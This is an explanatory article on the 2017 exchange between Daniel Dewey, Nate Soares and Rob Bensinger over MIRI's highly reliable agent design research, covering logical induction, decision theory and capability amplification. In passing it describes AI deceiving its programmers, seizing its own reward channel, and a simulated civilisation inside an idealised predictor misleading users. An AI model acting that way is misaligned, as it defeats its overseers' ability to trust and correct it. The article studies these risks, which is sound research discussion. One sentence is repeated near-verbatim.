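# Nate Soares's and Rob Bensinger's Replies to Daniel Dewey's Critique of MIRI's Agent Design Research

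## MIRI's research programme and Dewey's doubts about it, up to July 2017

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, concerned with the dangers of advanced AI. In the mid-2010s it mainly researched highly reliable agent design (HRAD), an attempt to work out mathematically how an AI system should reason and make decisions. Daniel Dewey led technical AI safety grantmaking at the Open Philanthropy Project, an American funder. In July 2017 he published his doubts about HRAD on the Effective Altruism Forum in a post titled *My current thoughts on MIRI’s “highly reliable agent design” work*. Nate Soares, then MIRI's executive director, and Rob Bensinger, who worked on its research communications, replied in the comments. All three cared about alignment, which means making an AI system pursue what its designers or users intend, but they disagreed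 about how much theory it requires.

The two organisations knew each other well. MIRI began in 2000 as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence and spent years mainly writing and talking about AI risk. In 2013 it turned to technical research and took its present name. Soares had run MIRI since June 2015, and Bensinger had worked there since 2013. According to a TEDxVienna speaker biography, Dewey had once been a MIRI research associate, and had also been a fellow at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute and a software engineer at Google. His employer had started as a joint project of the charity evaluator GiveWell and Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. It became independent only in June 2017 (GiveWell, 2017) and renamed itself Coefficient Giving on 18 November 2025.

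### What MIRI was trying to describe

The name HRAD comes from Soares and Fallenstein's (2014) research agenda, *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*. Dewey defines it as research that tries to describe how reasoning and decision-making work at a basic level, in a way that is "complete, principled, and theoretically satisfying". Ideally, the results would combine into a full description, ignoring efficiency, of an AI system that pursues some goal in the world, along with an explanation of why no other description would do.

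Soares and Fallenstein use chess to explain why a description that nobody could run would still be useful. In 1950 Claude Shannon described an ideal player that searches the whole tree of possible moves and works backwards from the end. No computer can build that tree, but a programmer who understands the idea knows what a practical chess program is approximating. MIRI wanted an equivalent description for intelligence in general.

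Something close to it already existed. Solomonoff induction, which Ray Solomonoff proposed in 1964, is an ideal method of prediction that no real machine can run. The predictor sees one bit at a time and considers every computer program that might be producing the bits. A program n bits long starts with a weight of about 2⁻ⁿ, so simple explanations count for more. As each bit arrives, the predictor discards the programs that got it wrong and forecasts with the rest. AIXI, which Marcus Hutter defined in 2000 and which no real machine can run either, extends this method to choosing actions. At every turn, the agent picks the output with the highest expected reward, averaged over the weighted programs.

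The main complaint, which Bensinger had made in *The Problem with AIXI*, was about the split between agent and world. AIXI sits outside its environment and exchanges only sensory bits and action bits with it, whereas a real AI is a physical object that its surroundings can alter or damage in ways it never sees. Soares and Fallenstein add a second fault. AIXI's reward depends on what it observes, so a very capable agent of this type would have reason to seize control of its own observation channel. Dewey accepted most and perhaps all of MIRI's reasons for finding AIXI and Solomonoff induction unsatisfying, so he and MIRI did not disagree about whether the existing theory was flawed.

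Epistemology, the first of the four HRAD topics on Dewey's list, is the search for a theory of induction for a reasoner that is part of the physical world it reasons about. The theory should also account for the possibility that other intelligent agents are simulating the reasoner.

Decision theory is the study of which available action is best for an agent, and the hard cases are those where other parts of the world mirror the agent's choice. One example is a program that plays the prisoner's dilemma against an exact copy of itself. Each player gains by betraying the other, but both do better if both cooperate than if both betray. Under causal decision theory, which counts only what an action physically causes, the program should betray, since neither copy can affect the other. But the copies run the same code and must choose alike, so both would be better off cooperating. The right choice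 is much less clear when the opponent matches the agent only 98% of the time. Dewey also wanted a theory under which other agents can't profit by threatening the AI.

Logical uncertainty is uncertainty about facts that follow from what one knows but would take too much computation to work out. Soares and Fallenstein imagine a ball dropped into a box that contains a Rube Goldberg machine with two exits. A reasoner may know every part of the machine and still not know where the ball will come out. Standard probability theory cannot represent this uncertainty, because it assumes that a reasoner knows all the consequences of its own beliefs.

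Vingean reflection, named after the novelist Vernor Vinge, concerns how an agent can reason about a smarter one, such as a successor it is about to build. The agent cannot check what the successor would do in every situation, because if it could, the successor would not be smarter. It has to trust the successor on general grounds. But by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, a sufficiently powerful consistent formal system cannot prove its own consistency, so an agent that relies on proofs in such a system cannot fully vouch for a successor that relies on the same system.

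### The 2016 review

A year before Dewey's post, Open Philanthropy had considered a grant to MIRI and found the research so hard to judge that it organised a review. MIRI chose five recent results that it thought noteworthy, all of them HRAD work. Four were on logical uncertainty and one was on systems that reason about computations like their own. Open Philanthropy brought in four technical advisers (Paul Christiano, Jacob Steinhardt, Christopher Olah and Dario Amodei) and eight anonymous outsiders (seven computer science professors and a graduate student). Dewey separately spent about 100 hours trying to understand the agenda.

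The reviewers mostly found the work technically nontrivial but unimpressive. The exception was a paper by Benya Fallenstein and Ramana Kumar on reflection in a theorem prover, which its outside reviewer thought relatively few computer scientists could have produced. The advisers generally doubted that solving MIRI's problems would be crucial for reducing the risk. They strongly agreed that the work was especially unlikely to be useful if deep learning led to transformative AI within 20 years. Summing up their discussion, Open Philanthropy compared MIRI's total output to one to three years of work by "an intelligent but unsupervised graduate student". It gave MIRI $500,000 after deciding against $1.5 million a year for two years.

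MIRI (2016) called the reviews "generally negative" and the criticisms reasonable on the whole. Soares (2016), in *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project’s Anonymized Reviews*, conceded that two of the papers were not particularly compelling on their own. He argued that they were valuable because combining them led to logical induction, a method for assigning probabilities to mathematical claims before anyone has proved or refuted them. Logical induction was the fifth item in the review and the result MIRI rated highest. MIRI had not yet written it up and asked for confidentiality, so only Dewey and Christiano assessed it, and the outside reviewers did not see it.

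Owen Cotton-Barratt, a researcher who donated to MIRI after the review, thought the graduate-student comparison was quite unfair. He saw much of MIRI's contribution as stating problems precisely for the first time, after which the solutions may not be technically hard. He also argued that quick progress is easier in an established field than in one that still lacks foundations. He found it plausible that MIRI's output matched that of some of the most talented mathematics doctoral students he knew at Oxford.

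Steinhardt answered that the reviewers had looked at the quality of the theory as well as the difficulty of the theorems. He quoted from Open Philanthropy's *Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent Papers from MIRI’s Agent Foundations Research Agenda* (2016), where one reviewer asks why the properties defined in a MIRI paper are the right ones to study. Cotton-Barratt conceded the point, but he was still inclined to give MIRI the benefit of the doubt on work whose value it had not managed to explain, while Open Philanthropy was not. I would put little weight on the student comparison, which is a rough measure of quantity.

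The student comparison deserves little weight because it is a rough measure of quantity, and the dispute was about whether MIRI had picked the right questions.

Soares suspected that the deeper disagreement lay outside the papers. He and the advisers both expected that, by default, people would build the first smarter-than-human systems without a principled understanding of how those systems reason. Compared with the advisers, he thought alignment would be much harder in that case, and he was more hopeful that basic research could change which kind of AI comes first. In a public question session that October, MIRI (2016) said that a central disagreement with Christiano was how hard it would be to align AI without such an understanding, but added that other advisers might not see it that way.

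### The case Dewey wrote for MIRI

Dewey's post had to begin by saying why MIRI thought HRAD mattered, and this proved difficult. Open Philanthropy had put more than 100 hours into drafting detailed arguments, some of it in conversation with MIRI, and the drafts neither captured MIRI's views well nor persuaded the funder's staff. So Dewey fell back on a simpler "basic case", in wording that was his own or that of Holden Karnofsky, Open Philanthropy's executive director. In paraphrase:

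1. Advanced AI will have a huge impact, and with many plausible systems people will be unable to intervene once the system is capable enough.
2. Without a satisfying description of how an AI system should reason and decide, its designers will probably make many mistakes.
3. Even minor design mistakes are likely to cause catastrophic misalignment.
4. It follows that designers who lack such a description will probably cause a catastrophe. The right way forward is to understand deeply what one is building, and to start with that description.
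5. The case does not depend on particular predicted failures or on matching them to particular HRAD problems. It rests on the value of fundamental understanding against "unknown unknowns".

Soares later called this a decent summary but amended the third and fifth points. Dewey also described HRAD more sympathetically as basic science. Faraday, Maxwell, Einstein, Nash and Turing all worked from a sense that something lacked an explanation, and they found truths few could have predicted.

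Dewey agreed with much of the argument. He thought that advanced AI would matter enormously, that some design mistakes would be catastrophic, and that people should be very worried if they had no description of what a system is doing that justifies confidence in its alignment. But he doubted that HRAD would supply that description.

### Three reservations

Dewey gave most of his claims a credence, or subjective probability. He put the chance that HRAD would apply to advanced AI at about 25%, with a question mark. He knew of no case in which a complete set of axioms for an AI system had helped anyone predict, explain or fix a problem in a real one. AIXI was the obvious candidate, but he could report only that two accomplished machine learning researchers found it a useful source of inspiration. Axioms might also require too much computation, and an approximation practical enough to run might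 lose the properties that made them attractive, though he said he had gathered no evidence on this. Even a correct description of a real system in terms of the axioms might not help. For example, one can perhaps describe a neural network that learns to predict its inputs as an approximation of Solomonoff induction and still learn nothing about how it might fail.

This reasoning depends on how much future AI resembles present AI. If the resemblance is close, early HRAD results should already apply to current systems, and Dewey saw no sign that they did. In the comments he suggested looking at AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program. It has to estimate the outcome of a search too large to complete, which is a case of logical uncertainty, so perhaps HRAD could help explain how such a program might go wrong. A large part of his 25% came from the possibility that advanced AI would look quite different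 from the systems of 2017, and he did not know how to get much evidence about that case.

His second reservation was that few AI researchers had taken up HRAD. He would have expected good basic science to win over a reasonable number of them, and he called the advisers' assessment probably his biggest piece of evidence here. MIRI worked outside academia and wrote in an unusual style, which might explain some of the indifference. But the reviewers had described the papers accurately, and researchers had taken up other topics from MIRI's agenda, including corrigibility (designing a system so that people can correct it or shut it down). As a counterexample to his own argument, Dewey noted that MIRI's decision theory, which he was fairly sure was a significant advance in philosophy, had also won few professional advocates. He still held that view because a handful of philosophers who had seriously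 studied the work supported it, and he knew of no comparable group for HRAD.

A commenter on Dewey's post objected that all four advisers either had a machine learning background or favoured a machine learning approach to alignment, and so might share a blind spot. The objection has some force because Dewey's argument relied heavily on their opinion. Another commenter pointed out in response that Christiano had first pursued MIRI's approach and then moved away from it. But Open Philanthropy noted that Christiano had also thought about these topics longest of the four and tended to be the most optimistic about MIRI's work.

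Dewey's third reservation was that he saw a better option, which he called "learning to reason from humans". In most machine learning, a system is trained to do something else, such as collect reward, and its way of making decisions is a by-product. Dewey's option was to train the reasoning directly, so that it matches what people demonstrate or wins their approval. The system could then reach a very harmful decision only through a chain of steps that people endorse. It could also learn to recognise unfamiliar or high-stakes situations, and to act cautiously and consult people more in them. Following Christiano, whose writing shaped this part of the post, Dewey argued that the system need not copy human judgement perfectly.

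He was about 75% confident that other research, especially this approach, looked more promising than HRAD. The approach suited existing methods. In a talk the same year, *Potential Risks from Advanced AI*, Dewey (2017) praised joint work by OpenAI and DeepMind in which people rated a system's behaviour and the ratings guided its learning. The approach also did not require researchers to spot and formally solve every critical problem of reasoning in advance. If a gap in basic theory did matter, he thought some informative failures would probably show up in earlier, weaker systems, though others might appear only in very capable ones.

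Dewey called these arguments "pretty loose". He thought learned reasoning might be much harder to align than formally specified reasoning once a system far exceeds human ability, and that parts of HRAD, such as logical uncertainty, might be necessary. Little work had gone into either question.

### What the 10% means

Given his first two reservations, Dewey had a credence of about 20% that mature HRAD would significantly help researchers build aligned AI if they did relatively little other alignment research. Taking other research into account lowered this to about 10%, the figure he thought relevant for decisions. He did not present these numbers as a calculation, but if HRAD has to apply before it can help, his 25% credence that it would apply implies that he expected applicable HRAD to be useful about four times in five. His main doubt was therefore whether it would fit real systems at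 all. The fall from 20% to 10% suggests that he expected other work to make HRAD unnecessary in about half the cases where it would have helped.

The 10% also assumes that HRAD reaches maturity, so it doesn't account for the chance that MIRI fails to develop it that far. Some of it reflects Dewey's respect for MIRI's staff more than their arguments. They had been early to describe the alignment problem, and Dewey thought it would be a mistake to put the chance that they were closer to the truth than he was as low as 1%.

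Dewey was "excited to support at least some HRAD work" because he saw a one-in-ten chance that it would help significantly with a problem this serious. He also thought other funders and AI researchers were likely to neglect it, so money spent there could make a difference if the work turned out to matter, and MIRI could expand as soon as it had the funds. But he expected most of the value of his grants to come from increasing the number of people who knew both machine learning and the risks, and HRAD attracted few of them. He wanted enough HRAD work to continue for evidence about its usefulness to accumulate and for other researchers to come across it. He thought MIRI's existing size was about right for that and was ambivalent about paying for it to grow, although Open Philanthropy (2017) made it a much larger grant later that year.

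## Soares's reply: what theory is for

In his first comment on *My current thoughts on MIRI's "highly reliable agent design" work*, Soares answered a few passages of Dewey's text in turn. MIRI and Open Philanthropy were still discussing many of the points in private, and he offered only "a few quick public responses". They are short, and some of the reasoning behind them is in his earlier writing.

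### Small mistakes and obvious failures

In stating MIRI's case, Dewey had written that "even minor mistakes" in the design of an advanced AI were likely to cause catastrophe. Soares preferred the narrower claim that many seemingly small mistakes, if made early, leave designers with a system that is extremely hard to align. He compared these mistakes to a decision about strings in the programming language C.

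A string is a run of characters in a computer's memory, and a program needs a way to find where it ends. One method stores the length first, so "cat" becomes the number 3 followed by three letters. C's designers instead put a byte with the value zero, the null terminator, after the last letter. Either way "cat" takes up four bytes, and in the early 1970s the choice looked like a matter of convenience.

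But a C program can find the end of such a string only by reading until it reaches a zero. If the zero is missing, the program keeps reading whatever comes next in memory, which may be somebody's password. Writing a string is even more dangerous, because C's standard copying function copies everything up to and including the zero and can't check how much room the destination has. If a program sets aside 8 bytes for a name and a user types 20 letters, the function writes 21 bytes, and the last 13 overwrite neighbouring data. An attacker who chooses those bytes carefully may be able to take over the program. Storing the length makes it easy to check whether a string will fit, but the program must still do the check.

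The example fits Soares's amended claim, because the choice did little harm until other people had built decades of software on top of it, and by then it was very hard to reverse. The example is weaker support for the idea that theory is the remedy. C's designers knew about the alternative, since BCPL, a language from which C descends, stored string lengths. They couldn't foresee a world of networked computers and hostile users, and a better theory of strings would not have helped them foresee it.

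Soares also denied that MIRI was asking for perfection. He expected any large piece of software to have plenty of trivial flaws, and he didn't think the code of an artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system with broad abilities comparable to a person's, had to be bug-free or proven safe to be worth running. Even a serious flaw, he thought, would most likely just keep the system from working. He thought a safety-conscious team would most likely fail either because it hit a capabilities roadblock and never reached AGI, or because it could easily see that its system was misaligned but couldn't fix it in any reasonable time.

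Dewey found this "particularly helpful to know", and it changes the argument he had summarised. The team now sees the problem but can't fix it, so catastrophe no longer depends on a careful team overlooking a small error. Soares did not explain how this leads to catastrophe, but presumably someone runs the system anyway, or a less careful rival finishes first. On this account, theory mainly saves time, because a team that understands its system can repair it sooner.

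### A digit of pi

Dewey's version of the case for HRAD ended by saying that fundamental understanding helps protect against "unknown unknowns". Soares would have emphasized these less. He wrote that MIRI often focused on kinds of failure it thought were easy to foresee, and that it prioritized a basic problem when solving it would help with many failures at once, foreseen or not.

His example was logical uncertainty. Soares argued that any system that thinks realistically about the physical world has to deal with logical as well as empirical uncertainty, and that developers who understood only the empirical kind would have to rely on guesswork and trial and error in key design decisions. MIRI studied logical uncertainty for this reason, not because anyone had a particular disaster in mind. He expected that ways to direct a system's thinking at the right problems would be especially hard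 to improvise late in development.

*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016), which Soares co-authored, illustrates the two kinds of uncertainty with a coin toss you didn't see and a computer that calculates whether the 87,653rd digit of pi is odd or even. No amount of thinking will tell you how the coin landed, but you could work out the digit by thinking for long enough.

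One law of probability is that if A implies B, then B is at least as probable as A. In standard logic, every statement implies any true statement. So if this digit is a 7, "1 + 1 = 2" implies that it is, and the claim that it is a 7 must have probability 1, just as 1 + 1 = 2 does. If the digit is not a 7, the claim implies that 1 + 1 = 3, so its probability must be 0. Anyone who obeys the law must therefore already know the digit. A sensible person who hasn't worked it out gives each of the ten digits a probability of 1/10, and would think 10 cents a fair price for a ticket that pays $1 if the digit is a 7.

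An Open Philanthropy adviser had pointed out in 2016 that the law requires probabilities of 0 or 1 only when a reasoner's probabilities respect the logical relations between statements. Soares accepted the correction but answered that probabilities that ignore those relations don't help in reasoning about logic, so the problem was how to relax the law without abandoning it.

### What logical induction achieved

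Garrabrant and his co-authors relaxed it using an imaginary market. Each statement has a share that pays $1 if the statement is true and nothing if it is false. The reasoner's probability for the statement on a given day is the price at which it will buy or sell the share. Meanwhile, a slow process proves theorems one after another. The logical induction criterion is roughly that no trader with an efficiently computable strategy and a limit on its losses can make unlimited profits at these prices.

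Suppose the reasoner priced a share in "this digit is a 7" at 30 cents for one distant digit of pi after another. A trader could sell it a share each time, collecting 30 cents and paying out $1 about one time in ten, for an average profit of 20 cents. The trader would make about $200 over a thousand digits, and the profit would keep growing. A reasoner that meets the criterion cannot keep offering such prices. If there is no quick way to predict the digits of pi, its prices for late digits must settle near 10 cents, and they do so before it has proofs of those digits.

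Philosophers and mathematicians had been listing the properties of good reasoning about logic since at least 1950. Garrabrant and colleagues made a substantial mathematical advance by proving that many of these properties follow from their single criterion and giving an algorithm that satisfies it. The algorithm's beliefs become logically consistent in the limit. It also learns to have accurate beliefs about its own beliefs while avoiding the standard paradoxes of self-reference.

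"Logical Induction" calls its algorithm "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical". The algorithm uses its resources inefficiently and has no method for choosing what to reason about. Its guarantees hold only in the long run, with poor bounds on how long that is. Soares had already told Open Philanthropy's reviewers that MIRI was not looking for practical algorithms. The existing ideals of induction could not be computed at all, so he saw even a hopelessly slow method as progress.

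Long-run guarantees fall short for safety because a real system has to act before they apply. An Open Philanthropy adviser had made this objection to one of the papers that led to logical induction. A system with a finite computing budget could satisfy the paper's condition and still be certain of something it had not proved, as long as more computation would eventually correct it. On the other hand, a system that never found some pattern might still be safe if it were appropriately uncertain. In the thread under Dewey's post, Christiano argued that MIRI's approach did not avoid the reliability problems of machine learning, because logical inductors have analogous ones.

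The result has remained useful as theory. *Math for AI safety* (2026), an invitation to mathematicians, presents it as one way for a program to estimate whether its opponent will cooperate before it can prove the answer either way. That use is fairly different from the engineering benefit Dewey was asking about.

### Shannon, Turing, Bayes and Pearl

Dewey had found no case in which a complete set of axioms for an AI system had helped anyone with a real system. Soares replied that this "seems reasonable to me in general". He thought AIXI had had limited influence partly because its components, such as complexity penalties and tree search, were already in use, and combining them adds little for someone who knows them. He pointed to Shannon, Turing and Bayes, and to two sections of his post *MIRI's Approach* (MIRI, 2015), for clearer examples of useful theory.

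One section begins with Edgar Allan Poe, who argued in 1836 that a famous chess-playing automaton was a hoax. He was right about the hoax, but he also argued that no machine could play chess, because each step of a calculation follows necessarily from the last and chess moves do not. Shannon's ideal player was a counterexample, and Soares thought that a programmer who knew only what Poe knew would not have been ready to write a practical chess program. The other section cites as precedents Alan Turing and Alonzo Church, whose theory of computation proved useful once computers existed, and Andrey Kolmogorov. Kolmogorov put probability on a sound footing after centuries in which people who tried to formalise uncertainty had reasoned themselves into paradoxes.

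Probability theory is the strongest of these examples, because Soares could say what it does for an engineer. Under Bayes's rule, a hypothesis's probability after new evidence is proportional to its earlier probability multiplied by the probability of that evidence if the hypothesis is true. A hypothesis that starts with zero probability therefore stays at zero whatever the evidence. An engineer who knows this can look for zeros in a system's starting assumptions and predict what it will never learn. The check works on many designs and doesn't require building a perfect Bayesian reasoner. Soares expected a good formal account of logical uncertainty to be useful "in analogous ways".

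This answers part of Dewey's objection, because Soares defends the usefulness of principles that engineers can apply one at a time rather than that of the complete description. But he named no result about logical uncertainty that had helped with a real system the way the rule about zeros does. He was not sure whether he and Dewey disagreed about the value of such principles or had misunderstood each other. Dewey wrote that he was thinking the point over so that he could respond well, but he did not return to it in the thread.

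Soares's comment also mentioned Judea Pearl, who helped develop graphical models, which break a large calculation about probabilities into small local ones. Soares had used Pearl's work in an argument before, in a 2015 debate about *MIRI's Approach* on the forum LessWrong, where he posted as So8res. He said that the expert systems of the 1970s had run on ad hoc rules until Pearl and others supplied the missing concepts and "a whole class of ad-hoc solutions were superseded". Jacob Cannell, another user, disputed the history. He said that graphical models quickly replaced or supplemented expert systems only in a few fields such as medical diagnosis, and that hand-built rules remained dominant for decades in robotics, vision and speech. He credited neural networks with replacing those rules in most fields, though not yet in robotics. Cannell was wrong about speech recognition, where hidden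 Markov models, a simple kind of graphical model, had been standard since the 1980s. But neural networks did bring about the larger change, and researchers built them without waiting for a theory of why they worked.

In the same debate, Soares imagined asking a programmer from the future how an AGI builds its model of the world. He strongly expected the programmer to be able to explain how to set up a system that does this. The alternative answer he mentioned, "just a big neural net that I trained for a long time", is much closer to how the leading systems of 2026 were built. That counts against his 2015 expectation about how people would build capable AI. It is weaker evidence against his case for HRAD, which by 2016 already included the assumption that people would, by default, build such systems without a principled understanding.

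### Did foreseeable failures guide the research?

Soares's passage on failures confused Dewey. Soares had said that MIRI focused on failures it could foresee, but his example was logical uncertainty, a problem MIRI had chosen without any particular failure in mind. Dewey asked for an example or two of failures that an HRAD topic addresses. He had previously thought that failure modes were the wrong way to understand the research, and Soares's example seemed to him to confirm this.

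In his second comment Soares listed three views that he did not want people to attribute to MIRI. These were that nobody can predict in broad terms how AGI is likely to go wrong, that such predictions don't matter for choosing research, and that the best response to the risk is to advance understanding of AGI in a "fairly undirected way". He then listed three that he did hold:

- All of MIRI's research decisions drew on a background view in which many important kinds of failure are predictable. A system may steer towards extreme solutions. It may pursue something that matches its designers' intentions while it is weak and no longer matches them once it is strong. It may also have reason to mislead its programmers, if their false beliefs would help it reach its objective.
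- The main case for HRAD was that it would help "in a gestalt way" with many known failures and plausibly with unknown ones. For example, a basic understanding of counterfactual reasoning (reasoning about what would happen if an agent acted differently) would improve people's general understanding of the first AGI systems. That would make it likelier that they could deal with deception, unstable goals and other problems.
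- There usually isn't a simple relationship between one open problem and one failure. But MIRI would have had different priorities if it had expected very different failures, or had thought that nobody could predict any.

These statements are consistent with his first comment. A list of likely failures can convince researchers that they need to understand how AI systems reason, and they can use another method to decide which gap to study first. In 2016, Soares had said that MIRI's researchers usually imagined designing an aligned system with a computer the size of Jupiter and looked for obstacles they could not overcome even then, rather than working backwards from imagined disasters. Which of these obstacles to pursue was "very much a question of mathematical intuition". So Dewey's reading was about right for the choice of individual topics.

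Soares didn't explain how the expected failures affected that choice. He wrote that different failures would have meant different priorities, but not what those priorities would have been. For example, he didn't say whether MIRI would have dropped its work on counterfactuals if deception had seemed unlikely. Without such an explanation, an outsider can't easily tell MIRI's research from the undirected kind he disowned.

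He had come closer to an answer in 2016, when he described the whole problem of AI as finding an input that makes a certain function's output large. The input is the agent's next action, and the output is how good the universe would be if the agent took it. Nobody can calculate that output exactly, so the agent needs a way to reason under logical uncertainty. It also needs a decision theory to define what "if the agent took it" means. This is a good reason to think both topics matter to any capable agent, but it does not link either to deception or unstable goals in particular.

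### Testing the argument

Soares concluded from his historical examples only that AI "is the kind of problem that admits of basic theory". The examples support that conclusion, but they don't show that MIRI had found the right theory to work on. They also don't show how often attempts to find such a theory succeed, because he chose examples that had succeeded. A full list of those attempts would have to include AIXI. In 2015 he had counted work in that tradition as a point in his favour, noting that DeepMind's founders regarded the completion of Shane Legg's thesis as one of four signs that the time was ripe to start on AGI. By 2017 he was explaining why AIXI had so little influence.

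MIRI's way of finding problems could also have led it to the wrong ones, as Kaj Sotala, a writer on AI risk, suggested in the 2015 debate. One of MIRI's puzzles was how an AI that wants to make diamonds should keep its goal if it discovers that carbon atoms are not the basic stuff of the world. Sotala suspected that the puzzle came from imagining a reasoner with unlimited computing power and a single true model of everything. A real system would switch between rough and detailed models as the task required, and its designers would face a different problem, how to keep those models consistent with one another. Soares had said that a designer can always leave extra computing power unused. Sotala answered that assuming the extra power may still draw researchers' attention to the wrong problems.

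Help "in a gestalt way" is also hard to check, because it doesn't name a specific failure that the theory should prevent. Rice and Manheim (2022), in *Arguments about Highly Reliable Agent Designs as a Useful Path*, quote Soares's sentence as an example of the argument from becoming less confused and give two objections to it. Other alignment research might reduce confusion just as well, and there may be too many steps between an inexact theory and a working AI. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, had made the second objection, arguing that inexact theories become unreliable when people build several layers on top of them. Rice (2020), in *Plausible cases for HRAD work*, noted that the precedents MIRI's staff cite, such as Turing's and Shannon's work, are precise mathematical theories. That is awkward for Soares because his best precedents all had a precision that the gestalt benefit does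 not require.

### A partial role for theory

In the comments on Dewey's post, Sotala suggested a more limited use for HRAD, based on software in which several processes share the same data. Suppose two processes each add $50 to an account that holds $100. If both read the balance before either writes, both write $150, and one deposit is lost. Programmers can prevent this by letting a process lock the data it is using, but then two processes may each lock data the other needs and wait forever.

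Temporal logic lets programmers state precisely how a program should behave over time. For example, they can require that two processes never change an account balance at once, and that any process that requests access eventually gets it. They can then design the software to meet these requirements and check that it does. Temporal logic doesn't cover how the program looks on screen or how much memory it uses. Sotala thought a mature HRAD might similarly provide formal requirements, and a model that applies to one part of an AI's design, without ever describing the whole.

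Dewey called this "an interesting comparison". It offers a way around his complaint about complete axioms, and it would make HRAD easier to judge, since a system either meets a stated condition or does not. But programmers can use temporal logic because they can point to the place in the code where a process holds a lock. Nobody writes beliefs or goals into a trained neural network that way, so researchers would first have to find them. The history of temporal logic also fits Dewey's expectations better than MIRI's. In 1965 Edsger Dijkstra published a solution for processes interfering with one another, and in 1977 Amir Pnueli proposed temporal logic for reasoning about programs. Programmers had met the failures in working systems before they had the logic to describe them, whereas MIRI hoped to have its theory before anyone built an AGI.

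## Bensinger's reply and the dispute over learning from humans

Soares's comments did not address the research Dewey preferred to HRAD, on training AI to reason in ways that people demonstrate or approve. Bensinger discussed it elsewhere in the thread, replying to an anonymous commenter who had offered two guesses about why MIRI was unimpressed by it. The first was that MIRI wanted to reduce the risk of an AI catastrophe to almost zero, which seemed to require mathematical certainty about what happens inside the AI. The second was that MIRI wanted an AI that could help create an optimal world, and a system that depends on people's approval might never exceed their judgement.

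Bensinger answered that neither motive explained MIRI's choice of research, or its belief that learning from people was unlikely to be enough. To describe the real disagreement, he quoted Christiano's comments on an earlier post. Christiano put the chance that his overall approach could work at "something like 50-50" and took MIRI's answer to be "obviously not". He thought researchers should try the easy approaches extensively before rallying behind "a crazy hard approach". He understood MIRI to believe that it had already ruled out the easy ones, for complicated and subtle reasons.

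In that earlier exchange Bensinger had accepted this account with one correction. He didn't think Soares would claim to have ruled out every approach that looks easy at first sight, because the two sides also disagreed about which approaches look easy. An agent with a defined objective is a familiar idea in computer science and economics. Bensinger expected the average game theorist to find it much less weird than Christiano's plan, in which AI systems help train more capable ones. Soares and his colleagues doubted the subtle arguments that the plan might be easy after all.

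The correction matters because if Christiano's plan is the strange one, he has to explain why it would work, and MIRI doesn't have to explain why it wouldn't. But a plan's strangeness to a game theorist is weak evidence about whether it would work. Bensinger reported MIRI's doubt about learning from people but did not argue for it.

Dewey expected every approach, including HRAD, to fall well short of proof, though successful HRAD might cover more of the gap with formal arguments. As for the optimal world, he hoped that people would approve of basing some decisions on what they would want if they knew more and thought faster. An AI trained on those people could then come to the same view.

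### Capability amplification

Christiano also answered the worry that such an AI could never surpass the people it learned from. A person can spend an hour on a task and train an AI to do it in milliseconds. That AI can then spend an hour on a harder task and train its successor to do that one in milliseconds. He used the term "capability amplification" for the step in which a slow, careful process produces better answers than the AI could give alone.

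Suppose a person has an hour to judge whether a long contract is fair. She can run many copies of an assistant that developers trained on easier questions. She asks one copy to list each side's obligations and another to look for conflicting clauses, then weighs the answers. Together they judge better than she or the assistant would alone, and she chose or approved each step. The developers then train a new assistant to give the group's answer almost at once, and she works with copies of that one in the next round. An hour contains 3.6 million milliseconds, so a fast assistant could contribute a very large number of small steps.

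People must also have enough time for the supervision. Jessica Taylor, then a MIRI researcher, illustrated Christiano's hope with the example of a person who spends a day checking a decision that took the AI one second. A day has 86,400 seconds, so people would spend less time than the AI only if they checked fewer than one decision in 86,400. Almost all decisions would then go unchecked, and training would have to make them as trustworthy as the few that people examine.

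One commenter on Dewey's post expected errors to compound over many rounds. If each round preserved 99% of what people cared about, 50 rounds would preserve only about 61%. Dewey had already quoted Christiano's answer in the post, which was that errors need not compound. An AI needs only the vaguest understanding of people to guess that they would not approve of being killed. If its idea of what they want is even roughly right, it will ask them what to do and avoid manipulating them, and they can correct its remaining mistakes. He compared the target to a massive crater of "good enough" behaviour around the right behaviour. The comparison holds only if the system keeps asking people what to do and accepting their answers as it becomes more capable.

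### The argument Bensinger left out

Early in 2017, after talking to Cotton-Barratt and Soares, Taylor had written out the main argument for HRAD. She distinguished top-level reasoning, which a system's designers understand, from subsystem reasoning, which the top level produces and which designers by default do not understand as an algorithm. For example, AlphaGo's designers understood how it searched through possible moves, practised against itself and adjusted its neural networks in training. They did not understand how its policy network, which suggests promising moves, chose them. The network may have been predicting the consequences of moves in some way.

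Taylor thought that the parts the designers understood still explained most of AlphaGo's performance. MIRI worried that this would not last. The first AI systems powerful enough to decisively change the world's situation would have to be good at choosing actions for their consequences. Researchers who don't know how such reasoning works can't write it into the top level, but a large enough search for systems that perform well may still produce it in a subsystem, along with a goal that nobody chose and that probably conflicts with human interests. MIRI hoped that HRAD would let designers put the reasoning at the top level, where they could direct it.

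Solomonoff induction, the ideal predictor that weighs every possible program, is an extreme case. One short program simulates the physics of a universe where, with enough computation, intelligent civilisations arise. One of them might work out that somebody is using the program's output as a prediction. It could then predict accurately until users relied on the predictor, and mislead them when that served its own ends. The designer would perfectly understand the predictor's rule for weighing programs without knowing anything about the civilisation.

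In the comments on Taylor's post, Soares corrected one point. He did not think people had to understand good reasoning to build a highly capable AI, and he wrote that he would be less worried if they did have to. He thought that understanding it would help people design systems that reason in "transparent boxes rather than black boxes".

This argument against learning from humans is much better than anything in Bensinger's comment, but its step about goals is weak. Training that rewards good performance also shapes what the system pursues, so its goal need not be random even if nobody chose it. Taylor noted that a system that reasons openly still needs the right objective, which HRAD would not supply. She also conceded that nobody had cleanly argued that the way to study good reasoning was through MIRI's particular topics, such as decision theory. The choice rested mostly on "intuitions that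 are (currently) hard to explicitly argue for".

Christiano accepted much of the diagnosis, agreeing that powerful AI would contain reasoning aimed at consequences and that developers could not avoid this by building something that "just" makes predictions. But he wanted to try aligning existing methods first, because researchers could work on concrete systems and because the work would matter most if advanced AI came soon. He also denied that designers had to find the right decision theory beforehand, because an agent that defers to people could start with a faulty one and let them correct it. He thought MIRI was picturing an agent that permanently commits to whatever it starts with.

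### Had Christiano's plan simply met fewer critics?

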